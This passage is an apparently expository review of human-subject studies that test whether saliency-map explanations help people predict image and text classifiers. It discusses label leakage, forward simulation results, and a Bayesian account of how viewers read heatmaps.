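Leakage can occur even without two networks that train together. Any mask computed from the classifier's answer depends on that answer, and some explainers, such as Liang and colleagues', receive the answer directly. CXPlain uses the true label, which nearly always matches the answer of a classifier this accurate. Liang and colleagues penalize hidden pixels that reveal the answer. This should discourage the explainer from encoding the answer in the positions of the pixels it shows, since those pixels leave matching holes in the hidden part.

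### Could a person read the code?

Someone who sees one white dot on a black square cannot know that this spot stands for 7, and without practice would guess correctly about one time in ten. Arbitrary codes are therefore much less of a problem in experiments with people than in experiments with networks.

But a code can have a natural link to the digit it stands for. *Have We Learned to Explain?* includes a comparison method, BASE-X, that marked some 1s and 7s by showing very few pixels or none. A participant might well guess "1" for a nearly empty picture, since a 1 has the least ink of any digit.

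A more worrying problem arises when the explanation reveals the classifier's answer without the reason for it. A classifier might misread an 8 as a 3 for some obscure reason to do with stroke thickness. An explainer that receives the answer "3" can keep pixels from the right-hand side of the 8 and hide the left-hand arcs that distinguish it from a 3. Everyone who sees the mask will say "3" and be right about the classifier, but they will have learned nothing about stroke thickness. This would happen even in a balanced test full of classifier errors, so fixing the digit-reading problem does not fix this one.

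Arbitrary codes can also mislead a study if the experimenter reveals the classifier's answer after every trial, because participants can start to connect positions with digits. Most adults could probably learn ten positions for ten digits in one session, and with only 3s and 8s they would have a single distinction to learn. Their scores would rise steadily, just as they would if participants were coming to understand the classifier. The experimenter could tell the difference only by removing the masks and asking for predictions on new, complete digits, where knowing the code doesn't help.

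### What a mask test does establish

A defender of the masked-digit test can accept all of this and still say that the test measures something real. People who have had no feedback are independent evaluators, much like EVAL-X. They did not train with the explainer and never learned its code, so they can go only by what the visible pixels look like. If they name the right digit, the visible pixels were enough for a person to name it, which no score from a co-trained network can show. That is worth knowing about an explanation meant for people.

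An experiment with chest X-rays in *Have We Learned to Explain?* supports this defence. The task was to tell an enlarged heart from a normal one. L2X was 75.0 percent accurate with its own predictor but only 54.0 percent accurate with the independent evaluator, which is close to chance. Two radiologists then ranked the regions that four methods had selected on 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57. Only two radiologists took part, and they judged sufficiency by eye instead of making diagnoses from the masked images. Still, REAL-X, which they ranked first, also did best with the independent evaluator.

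A score of 94 percent on masked 3s and 8s supports the claim that, for these people and these images, 25 visible pixels on a black background were usually enough to choose between a 3 and an 8, and that the choice usually matched the classifier's. If the classifier also gives the same answers on the masked images as on the originals, a researcher can also claim that the same pixels were usually enough for the classifier.

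A correct guess does not show that the classifier relied on those pixels when it had the whole digit. Handwritten digits are highly redundant, so many different sets of 25 pixels would probably be enough for a correct guess. Nor does it show that the pixels would be enough with ten digits to choose from, or that participants could predict the classifier's answer to the next image. If the explainer was given the answer before it selected the pixels, as with the 8 that becomes a 3, participants may have matched the classifier because of how the pixels were selected. Even then, the guess shows that the pixels were enough to make participants say "3".

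### The same problem in photographs

Photographs raise the same difficulties, since people can usually recognise what is in them. Studies published in 2026 address different parts of the problem.

A method can gain an unfair advantage in a mask test by showing more of the picture, so *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) gave every method the same area. The paper's own method scores whole shapes found in the image, such as a clock face, instead of single pixels. The study used 150 photographs, each from a different ImageNet class, and revealed the highest-scoring shape in each. For each of three competing methods, it revealed the highest-scoring pixels until they covered exactly the same area. Each of 43 participants was to see 20 masked photographs, five from each method, with the heatmap beside each one. The question was "What is this object?", and the options were four classes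 and "Not sure".

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% |

Accuracy differed significantly between methods (F = 4.4, p < 0.01). Each method had about 244 of the 976 trials, so the standard error of each score is around two points, and the order of the top two could easily be due to chance. Prabhakaran and colleagues also report that people answered fastest with MorphoSHAP, at a median of 6.78 seconds, and take this as a sign of low mental effort. However, their test found no significant difference in time. When the same participants saw all the heatmaps beside the full photograph and its correct label, they chose MorphoSHAP's as the best in 60.1 percent of trials and Grad-CAM's in 15.2 percent, although Grad-CAM's masks had produced the most correct answers.

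Prabhakaran and colleagues call the task forward simulation, but forward simulation means predicting the classifier's answer. They asked participants what the object was and scored the answers against the photograph's correct class. The difference would matter little with digits, because the classifier is nearly always right. It matters more with photographs like these, because standard ImageNet classifiers get roughly a fifth of them wrong.

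Showing an equal area for every method is a sensible control, much like giving every method 25 pixels in the digit experiment, but it doesn't ensure that the masks give people equal information. MorphoSHAP's shapes follow contours in the photograph, so if the chosen shape is the whole object, the mask's edge is the object's silhouette, and people might recognise a bird from that alone. Scattered pixels covering the same area have no such outline. The answer options could also help, because each class name came with a broad category, as in "Schipperke (Dog)", so someone who could make out a dog might not need to know the breed.

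*Disentangling Hallucinations* addresses the reading problem by testing with photographs of two objects, since recognising both objects does not reveal which one the heatmap is for. The models in this study compare images with text, so a user can type "dog" and get a heatmap of the regions that match. But typing "cat" may also highlight the dog, because the model represents the two words in similar ways. The paper proposes a method called orthogonal semantic projection to fix this. The model represents a word as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a direction in space. The method removes the part of that direction shared with a set of other words and uses only what remains to make the heatmap.

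The researchers used 50 photographs, each showing two objects, such as a horse and a dog. For each photograph, they made heatmaps for both objects and for one that was absent, using five existing methods with and without the projection, which gave 1,500 heatmaps in total. Participants did not know which word had produced the heatmap, and could choose either object or "None of them". Each participant judged 31 heatmaps, including an attention check that 98 percent of participants passed. They rated their confidence before learning the right answer, and afterwards rated how well the heatmap had worked.

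The projection improved accuracy significantly (F(1,1950) = 149.8, p < 0.001). A rough conversion of the F value suggests that the projection explained about 7 percent of the variation in accuracy that the other factors did not, a moderate effect. Confidence and trust also rose.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the right answer was the word the researchers had typed, not a decision the model had made. A program that drew a ring round the named object would get a perfect score for the objects that were present, however the model worked internally. Second, the projection's list of other words in the user study contained only the two objects in the photograph and the absent one, so it removed exactly the alternatives participants had to choose among. Someone using the method in practice would rarely know those alternatives in advance, and the benefit may be smaller with a general list.

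In *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) are the most careful about what their question means. Their program explains a classifier of facial expressions by drawing a sketch of the face, with lines that emphasise features such as a wrinkled nose. They asked participants which expression the picture conveyed, and they state that this measures communication, which is "subtly different" from predicting what the AI would have answered. They showed most of the explanations without the photograph behind them, because participants could otherwise have read the expression from the face. One exception was the photograph with its unimportant regions masked out, which they included because it is a popular form of explanation, but they warned that it had an unfair advantage.

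In the experiment, 176 people who had passed a screening test each completed 72 trials. In each trial, they saw a picture for between a thirtieth and a sixth of a second, chose one of six expressions, and marked which facial movements they had noticed. The chance rate for choosing an expression was 16.7 percent. At the shortest exposure, people agreed with the classifier more often when they saw a SketchXplain sketch than when they saw the photograph itself (p = 0.007). At longer exposures, the photograph did best. Plain saliency maps did worst, and extra time did not help. SketchXplain also did better than CLIPasso, an earlier sketching program that does not take the classifier into account. Except at the shortest exposure, people recalled facial movements better with SketchXplain than with any other display that left out the photograph.

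Some of that agreement is built in. As SketchXplain draws, it adjusts the lines so that a separate image-and-text model rates the sketch as similar to the classifier's predicted label. If the classifier predicts "happy", SketchXplain makes the sketch look happier. This is reasonable for communicating a label, and Zhang and colleagues say that their method rationalises the prediction and does not reveal the classifier's inner workings. But in a test of understanding, the sketch would leak the label of a photograph, just as the 8 that becomes a 3 leaks the label of a digit.

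A picture can help people guess a classifier's answer without explaining how the classifier works. One comparison picture was a simple outline of the face, which a program traced from the positions of the eyes, mouth and other landmarks without using the classifier. At the shortest exposure, people also agreed with the classifier more often when shown this outline than when shown the photograph (p < 0.0011). The outline only made the face easier to read, and contained no information about how the classifier worked or what it had answered.

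## Do saliency maps help people predict a classifier on new images?

In the stricter form of forward simulation, participants first study images with the classifier's answers, and some also see a saliency map for each image. Everyone then predicts the classifier's answers for new images without maps, so a map that only reveals the label doesn't help them. The test works best when the classifier gets many of the new images wrong. It also needs a group that never sees maps, because people can learn a lot about a classifier from its answers alone.

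A literature search found no study testing whether saliency maps help people predict a handwritten-digit classifier's output on new images, although one may exist. Zhou and Firestone's participants guessed a network's mistakes on altered digits, but saw no explanations. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) describes two experiments with 349 people and real MNIST mistakes, but the explanations were similar training digits. The evidence on saliency maps comes mostly from studies using photographs.

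### A gain of less than one image

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, used maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. This method starts with the network's score for a class and passes it back, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Write z_ij for what unit i contributes to unit j in the next layer, and R_j for the relevance that unit j has already received. Unit i then receives

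$$R_i=\sum_j\left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{+}}-\beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^{-}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{-}}\right)R_j,$$

where the plus and minus signs pick out positive and negative contributions. The researchers set α to 2 and β to 1. Since α − β = 1, the total relevance stays roughly constant from layer to layer, and the finished map divides the class score among the pixels. Red pixels support the class and blue pixels count against it.

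The network was designed to detect 20 kinds of object in photographs that could contain several at once. Participants predicted whether it would detect a cat in each of seven test photographs and a horse in each of seven others. To help them, each test photograph came with 12 similar ones from the training data. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and falsely detected it in the other three.

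The 64 participants, all with a technical background, formed four groups in a 2 by 2 design. Half saw saliency maps beside the examples, and some people in each half also saw a bar chart of the network's ten highest class scores. Nobody saw a map for a test photograph. Participants earned a 50 pence bonus for each correct prediction.

People who saw maps were right 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.1 percent for those who did not (p = 0.045). Over 14 photographs, that is about 8.5 correct answers instead of 7.7. A rough 95 percent interval for the gain, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from just above zero to 11 percentage points. The bar charts made no significant difference.

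The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 test photographs, six times correctly and four times wrongly, so a participant who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71 percent and beaten the average of both groups. Participants could have picked up this strategy from the examples, since nine of every 12 were detections. A participant who assumed that the network was always right would have scored only 43 percent.

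Participants leaned towards the second strategy. They predicted a correct output in 67.3 percent of cases, although the network was correct in only 42.9 percent. As a result, their predictions were accurate 79.4 percent of the time when the network was right, but worse than random guessing when it reported an absent animal (46.9 percent) or missed a real one (36.7 percent). Alqaraawi and colleagues are cautious about these three figures because they did not fully balance the order of the photographs and included none in which the network correctly reported no animal. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) builds on the idea that people expect a classifier to recognise the same things they do.

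The maps had a much larger effect on what participants talked about. When asked what the network was sensitive to, people who had seen maps mostly named things a map can highlight, such as legs or ears. These made up 83.9 percent of the features they mentioned, compared with 54.6 percent for people who hadn't seen maps. But someone who knows that legs matter still can't tell whether the network will find a horse whose legs are in shadow. A map doesn't show how far the score would fall without the legs, and it can't highlight a property of the whole picture, such as poor contrast. The maps were also nearly empty for animals the network had missed.

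Two earlier comparisons also give reason to doubt the 5.6-point gain. Alqaraawi's doctoral thesis, *Understanding the Role of Explanations in Computer Vision Applications* (2022), reports that maps made no significant difference in either. In a pilot study, people scored 67 percent with maps and 65 percent without. In the second comparison, another 64 people predicted the network's output for 12 photographs of horses, cats, cars and buses. The choice of photographs affected their accuracy far more than the maps did. They averaged 9.15 correct out of 12 when the network's scores were high and 6.47 when they were middling. One barely significant result out of three is weak evidence, though maps might have been more useful in the later study because its examples, unlike those in the earlier comparisons, looked like the test photographs.

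Alqaraawi then made the task easier by showing the map for the test photograph itself. A total of 144 people estimated the network's score on a five-step scale, first without a map and then with one. They were right 17 percent of the time without a map and about 30 percent with one. Random guessing would give 20 percent. Accuracy improved in all six groups, including one whose "maps" came from a simple edge detector that did not use the network. Part of the improvement may have come from looking at the photograph a second time. LRP did better than the edge detector, but the colours of an LRP map directly reflect the score people were trying to estimate, which is a mild form of label leakage.

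### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger test of this kind in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their screening. These participants were split across three experiments, each with eight groups of about 30. In each experiment, six groups saw maps from different explanation methods, and a baseline group saw only the images and the classifier's answers.

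The remaining group saw uninformative maps, which showed what tends to catch the human eye in a photograph and did not depend on the classifier. These maps served as a control because any extra picture might make people pay more attention to the task. If real maps helped only for that reason, the uninformative ones would help just as much.

Participants went through three rounds. In each, they studied five images with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new images. There were only two possible answers. The new images had no maps, but participants could look back at the training material, so the test did not depend much on memory. The researchers scored each method by dividing its group's accuracy by the baseline group's. If f(x) is the classifier's answer and ψ(x) is the participant's prediction after K training images, the score is

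$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x)=f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x)=f(x)\big)}.$$

The 0 marks the baseline group, who trained on the same images without explanations. The researchers combined the three rounds into a single number, where 1.20 means about 20 percent more correct predictions than the baseline group made. Grad-CAM computes its large highlighted regions from the gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the classifier's score changes.

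| Maps seen during training | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

*Significantly better than the baseline group, which has a score of 1 by definition.*

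The maps were most useful for wolves and huskies. The researchers had deliberately trained this classifier on biased data, so it relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. It got half of the images wrong, so recognising the animal didn't help people predict its answer. By the last round, the Grad-CAM group was right 84.1 percent of the time and the baseline group 62.9 percent. This difference, about one and a half images out of seven, is much more convincing than the gain for cats and horses.

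For leaves, the classifier separated two plant families that the researchers had chosen so that people could not tell them apart by overall shape. The useful clues were details such as the veins and the leaf margin. Even without maps, people reached 78.6 percent accuracy by the last round, so they learned a lot from the answers alone. Three kinds of map improved accuracy significantly, but by only 11 to 13 percent over the three rounds.

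The last experiment used images of kit foxes and red foxes, two classes that a standard ImageNet network often confuses. Again, the network had misclassified half of the images. None of the methods helped, and the eight groups did not differ significantly (F(7,233) = 1.26, p > 0.05).

The ranking of the methods also changed between experiments. The plain gradient tied for last among the real methods in the wolf experiment and for first in the leaf experiment, so a good result on one set of images is a poor guide to which method will work on another.

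Colin and colleagues report that the uninformative maps lowered performance, and conclude that "giving a wrong explanation is worse than giving no explanations at all". Their data support this only weakly. Averaged over the rounds, people with uninformative maps scored 3.0 percentage points below the baseline group for wolves and 3.8 below for foxes, but 1.6 above it for leaves. With about 630 answers per group, the standard error of such a difference is at least 2.8 points. The main text gives no significance test for either drop, and the overall test for foxes found no differences. The control does show that an extra picture was not enough to produce the gains from the best real maps.

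### Why did the maps fail for foxes?

Colin and colleagues used a deletion test to check whether the fox maps were less faithful, and found nothing unusual about them. In the two experiments where maps helped, some of the methods with the best faithfulness scores were among the least useful to people.

Faithfulness may still matter, because the six methods also differ in how cluttered and blurred their maps are, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing both the data and the AI. Their 200 participants looked at line graphs in which one stretch determined the AI's answer. A heatmap overlapped that stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent, depending on the group. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without, with the heatmaps visible throughout.

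In Baer and colleagues' study, participants predicted the classifier less accurately from heatmaps with 70 or 55 percent overlap than from perfect heatmaps (100 percent). They did no worse at 55 percent than at 70, and the comparison between 85 and 100 was inconclusive. So a badly wrong map makes people's predictions worse, but they may not notice the modest differences that usually separate real methods. Even with perfect heatmaps, only some participants predicted well above chance. Some of those who predicted accurately still described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

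Colin and colleagues also tried a rough measure of each map's complexity, but it did not explain the fox results either. They favor the explanation that a saliency map shows where the classifier found its evidence but not what the evidence was. If a map highlights snow, anyone can name it and look for it in the next photograph. If it highlights a fox's ears, which both species have, the viewer still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to their length, their width or how pointed they are.

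To test this idea, the researchers used an automated measure of visual similarity to compare the highlighted regions of the two classes in each experiment. The more alike the regions looked, the less the maps helped, and the fox regions were highly similar for every method. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three pairs of classes. The foxes differed from the wolves and leaves in other ways, any of which would produce much the same correlation.

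### Judging the answer and estimating accuracy

People can also use maps to decide whether to accept an answer they have already seen, which is a different task from forward simulation. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, studied how accurate a person and a network were together. They showed 320 lay people a photograph with the network's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was correct.

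Besides the confidence score, some groups saw a Grad-CAM map or a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the network's confidence. One group saw a map from a program that finds the most prominent object in any photograph without using the network. Another saw three nearest neighbours, the training photographs with the same label that the network represented most similarly. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

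| Shown with the confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet photographs, nearest neighbours were significantly better than Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM was no better than a map unrelated to the network. Nguyen and colleagues point out that heatmaps often highlight the main object whether the label is right or wrong. Neighbours can expose a mistake more directly. If the network labels a bird a lorikeet and the three lorikeets shown beside it have quite different colours, the label is probably wrong.

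For dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either neighbours or extremal perturbation than with the confidence score alone. Most participants could not tell similar breeds apart, so three neighbour photographs of a similar breed seemed to support a wrong label.

The choice of images strongly affected these scores. The network labeled only a third of the images correctly. It made ordinary mistakes on another third, and the rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the network fail. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67 percent, higher than any group scored on dogs.

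The results were more favourable to maps when accuracy was estimated for natural photographs in their usual proportions. On ImageNet, people with only the confidence score reached 84.8 percent, and people with heatmaps did a few points better, up to 88.8 percent. But the prominent-object map produced a similar gain, so the benefit need not have come from any information about the network. For natural photographs of dogs, people shown nearest neighbours did best, at 82.9 percent, while people with heatmaps did worse than the network alone.

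*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that passes back only positive signals and tends to pick out edges. The analysed data came from 166 graduates in information or communication technology. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with their maps, estimated the network's accuracy on the class from 0 to 100 percent, and predicted which of six further photographs it would classify correctly.

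With Grad-CAM, participants' accuracy estimates were off by 18.1 percentage points on average. The error was 2.2 points larger with Guided Backpropagation and 3.2 points larger with LIME, and both differences were significant. For single photographs, the Grad-CAM group made wrong predictions 37 percent of the time. The error rate was about 3 points higher with LIME, while the difference for Guided Backpropagation was not significant. Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven automated measures of map quality, so again the method that scored best on most measures was not the one that helped people most.

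Kares and colleagues had no group without maps, so their experiment can rank the three methods but can't show whether any of them helped. An error rate of 37 percent is not obviously good. The network, a standard ResNet-50, classifies about three-quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly, so if the test photographs were typical, someone who predicted "correct" every time would have been wrong about a quarter of the time.

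Qi and colleagues included a group without saliency maps in their study of a network that detects vehicles in driving scenes. The 68 participants clicked on the objects they expected the network to detect, before and after training. During training, everyone saw which vehicles the network had detected, which it had missed, and what it had mistaken for a vehicle. About half also saw saliency maps.

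After training, participants were better at predicting when the network would falsely report a vehicle, but no better at predicting which real vehicles it would miss. The saliency maps made no significant difference to either result. Participants also stopped assuming that the network performed as they did, but their estimates of its overall performance did not become more accurate.

The researchers tracked people's eye movements, turned the record for each image into a heatmap, and gave it the same deletion test as the saliency maps. The two kinds of map did about equally well (p = 0.96), which suggests that the saliency maps added little because people were already looking at the parts of the scene that mattered to the network. With so few people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

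### How digits differ from these photographs

Saliency maps improved people's predictions most when the classifier relied on the background. The black background of MNIST images contains no clue for a classifier to use unless a researcher adds one, such as a bright spot in the corner of every 3.

The leaf experiment used plant families that people did not know. The equivalent for digits would be numerals from another script. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) describes a study that paired MNIST digits with matching Kannada numerals and first gave participants an average image and a written label for each numeral. Participants judged classifications with the help of similar training examples, so the study did not test whether saliency maps improve prediction. But the materials would suit such a test, since people would have to learn the classes, as they did with the leaves.

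In other respects, digits may be easier than photographs. Alqaraawi and colleagues note that a lesson about one horse is hard to apply to another horse in a different pose. Because MNIST digits are centred, a lesson such as "ink at the upper left counts against a 3" carries over to the next image. The difference between where the important pixels are and what they show also matters less for a clear 3 or 8, because the left-hand arcs are either there or not.

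That advantage shrinks for the digits a classifier is likely to get wrong. In a hastily written 9 with a small gap at the top, the important region looks almost the same as it would in a 4, so a map that highlights it leaves the viewer with the same problem as a map that highlights a fox's ears. Clear digits have the same drawback as the driving scenes, because people probably look at the left-hand side of a 3 or an 8 without prompting. If the classifier uses the same strokes, they learn little from a map.

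## How do people turn a heatmap into a guess about the classifier?

A saliency map highlights pixels, but the viewer has to work out which answer they support. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto proposed a mathematical account of how people do this. They think people treat a classifier much as they would another person. In their account, people start by expecting the classifier to give the answer they would give themselves. They then compare the map with the ones they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and shift their guess towards the answer whose imagined map it most resembles.

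### The theory applied to a doubtful digit

The formula is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence:

$$P(c\mid e,x)=\frac{p(e\mid c,x)\,P(c\mid x)}{\sum_{c'}p(e\mid c',x)\,P(c'\mid x)}.$$

Here x is the image, e is the saliency map and c is a class, such as "4". P(c|x) is the prior, the probability that the viewer, before seeing a map, gives to the classifier answering c. The likelihood, p(e|c,x), measures how readily the viewer would have offered this map as a reason for calling the image c. The sum runs over all candidate classes c′, so the final probabilities P(c|e,x) add up to one.

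The likelihood depends on how similar two maps are:

$$p(e\mid c,x)=\lambda\exp\big[-\lambda(1-s_c)\big],\qquad s_c=\frac{\sum_i e_i\,e_i^{c}}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (e_i^{c})^2}}.$$

In this formula, e_i is the value of the displayed map at pixel i, and e_i^c is the value at the same pixel in the map the viewer would have drawn for class c. Their cosine similarity, s_c, is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap. The positive number λ sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps become less alike. The exponential curve comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard's law of generalisation. Shepard found that the more different two things seem, the less people apply what they have learned about one to the other, and that the decline is roughly exponential.

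With only two candidate classes, most of the formula cancels:

$$\frac{P(4\mid e,x)}{P(9\mid e,x)}=\frac{P(4\mid x)}{P(9\mid x)}\;e^{\lambda(s_4-s_9)}.$$

So only the difference between the two similarities matters.

This example, with invented numbers, uses the hastily written 9 with a gap at the top, which the classifier calls a 4. The viewer reads the digit as a 9 but thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the classifier will answer "4", and λ is 3. For simplicity, the digit has four regions: the gap, the left-hand stroke, the crossbar and the stem. To justify "4", the viewer would highlight the gap and the crossbar, written as (1, 0, 1, 0). To justify "9", they would highlight the left-hand stroke and the crossbar, which form the loop, written as (0, 1, 1, 0).

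| Map the viewer sees | Similarity to "4" map | Similarity to "9" map | Probability of "4" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the gap: (1, 0, 0.5, 0) | 0.95 | 0.32 | 63% |
| Only the crossbar: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 20% |
| All strokes but not the gap: (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0.41 | 0.82 | 7% |

A map that highlights the gap changes the viewer's mind. Highlighting only the crossbar has no effect because the viewer expects it for both digits. Gradient times input cannot mark a black gap, so it tends to produce maps like the one in the last row, which makes the viewer more confident of "9", the wrong prediction.

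The formula also implies that a map resembling neither expected map would leave the viewer's belief unchanged. That seems doubtful, because a person might take a very strange map as a sign that something had gone wrong.

### A test with 89 photographs

Yang, Folke and Shafto tested the theory with a standard ImageNet network that had classified 30 photographs correctly and 59 wrongly. For each photograph, participants chose which of two labels the network had given. One was the true label, and the other was the network's wrong answer or, if the network had been right, a class it often confused with the true one. A control group of 41 people saw only the photographs. Another 46 also saw a map for each photograph while predicting, which made the task the easier kind of forward simulation.

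The researchers took the prior for each photograph from the control group's answers and the expected maps from a drawing task. For the true label, 160 people outlined the object it named, but the researchers discarded 95 of them because their outlines differed too much from the average, leaving 65. The stricter cut-off they had planned led to the same conclusions. For the false label, 72 other people outlined the regions they believed the "robot" had attended to. The researchers averaged the drawings for each label. Only the false-label instruction asked people to think about the classifier, which may account for some of the difference between the expected maps.

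The control group chose the true label 73 percent of the time, although the network chose it for only about a third of the photographs. The table, calculated from the published regression, shows how often people predicted the network's answer.

| | Network was right | Network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without maps | 86% | 33% |
| With maps | 83% | 47% |

The maps improved people's predictions of the network's mistakes by 14 percentage points (p < 0.0001), but these predictions were still slightly less accurate than a coin toss. The 3-point drop on the network's correct answers is too small to distinguish from zero in this experiment. The effect also varied a lot between photographs, and people predicted less accurately with a map on 33 of the 89 photographs.

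An earlier experiment suggests that the drop is real. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) tested 631 people with the same type of network. Without explanations, people predicted 85 percent of its correct answers and 33 percent of its mistakes. Someone who recognised every image and assumed that the network did too would have predicted all of its correct answers and none of its mistakes. Across the whole study, saliency maps made people significantly better at predicting mistakes and significantly worse at predicting correct answers.

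Whether maps help overall therefore depends on how often the classifier is wrong. If the two effects from the 89 photographs held for a classifier with accuracy a, the net change in percentage points would be

$$14(1-a)-3a,$$

which is negative once a exceeds about 0.82. With a digit classifier that is right 99 percent of the time, the maps would lower people's scores on random images by nearly 3 points. This is only a rough calculation, but it shows why a set of images with two mistakes for every correct answer can make maps look more useful than they would be in ordinary use.

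The theory predicted both effects quite well, with a gain of 12 points on mistakes and a drop of 2 on correct answers, even though its formula doesn't include whether the network was right. Across the 89 photographs, the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.86. Much of this probably comes from the prior, which consists of real people's answers to the same photographs.

Predictions were significantly worse than the full theory's when the researchers used the prior alone (p = 0.006), replaced cosine similarity with the total pixel-by-pixel difference (p = 0.02), or replaced Shepard's curve with one that did not fall steadily (p = 0.003). They had preregistered all three comparisons. As a rough estimate from the published averages, the map comparison removes about 40 percent of the squared error that the prior leaves. Some of the remaining error must be chance variation,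 since only 40-odd people in each group judged each photograph.

### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. For example, if all birds are animals and no animals can fly, it follows that no birds can fly. People are more likely to reject this argument than the same argument about cats, which is equally valid, because they know that birds can fly.

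González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, looked for this bias in forward simulation. They asked 123 online workers to predict which words in a Wikipedia passage a question-answering program would select as its answer. One of the two programs was good at the task. The researchers had trained the other to select the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appeared. Asked when a word was first recorded, it might answer "recorded". Participants saw the program's real answer after every prediction, and the main analysis left out their first 15 predictions as practice.

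| Explanation | Odd program: gave its answer | Odd program: gave the true answer | Good program: gave its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 48% | 45% |
| Gradient | 69% | 6% | 79% |
| Integrated gradients | 58% | 22% | 84% |

Without explanations, people gave the true answer three times as often as the odd program's answer, even after watching the program follow its rule at least 15 times. Belief bias can't be the whole reason, because at least 36 percent of their answers matched neither answer. Some people may have guessed or had trouble choosing the right words.

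The explanations highlighted the ten words that most affected where the program's answer began and ended. They helped a great deal, but some of the improvement may be label leakage, because the highlighted words could include the answer itself.

Integrated gradients did better for the good program, while the plain gradient did significantly better for the odd one. A researcher who tested only the good program, which most digit classifiers resemble, would have chosen the method that was less useful for predicting unexpected behaviour.

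Beliefs may even affect how people read the heatmap. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), 50 online workers saw sentences with words in random shades of red and rated how important a particular word had been to a program that judged the sentence's tone. Colour had by far the largest effect, but people also gave higher ratings to emotionally charged words, which they would have used to judge the tone themselves. One participant gave a red full stop a lower rating because they couldn't see why it would be important. The effect of charged words was not significant in a follow-up with real explanations, so it needs more evidence. If it is real, Yang, Folke and Shafto's formula is incomplete, because it assumes that people see the map accurately and that their beliefs affect only the prior and the expected maps.

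### Prediction without prior knowledge

People also use their prior knowledge to notice mistakes, which is a reason not to remove it altogether. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) argues that an explanation derived only from a model can help people predict the model's answer, but can help them tell whether that answer is wrong only if they know something about the task. In the paper's experiment, 242 people predicted incomes from age and education with an AI's help. They agreed with the AI more often when the researchers renamed the two attributes "feature A" and "feature B".

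Baer and colleagues used artificial line graphs so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Each graph had 200 points and wandered at random. Within one stretch of 30 points, the researchers added a peak for class A or a dip for class B. The random parts contained similar bumps, so participants needed the heatmap to find the added peak or dip. The heatmap marked its location without revealing the class, which rules out label leakage. Participants had to look at the line under the highlight and learn from feedback how the classes differed.

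The researchers made an explanation less correct by moving the highlight sideways. At 70 percent correctness, the highlight missed 9 of the 30 important points and covered 9 unimportant ones. The table shows the results from the 20 test trials without feedback, where random guessing would give 50 percent.

| Explanation correctness | Average prediction accuracy | Described the right pattern afterwards |
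|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the AI's 20 answers, while many others stayed near chance. When the heatmaps were 70 or 55 percent correct, nobody predicted more than 15. Poor heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI.

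Someone who already knew the rule could probably have applied it using a heatmap that was 70 percent correct, since it still covered most of the peak or dip. The difficulty may therefore have been in learning the rule. In the 20 training trials, only the group with fully correct heatmaps rose clearly above chance, and it did so by the seventh trial. Every group saw heatmaps, so the experiment can't show whether the poor ones misled people or just failed to help.

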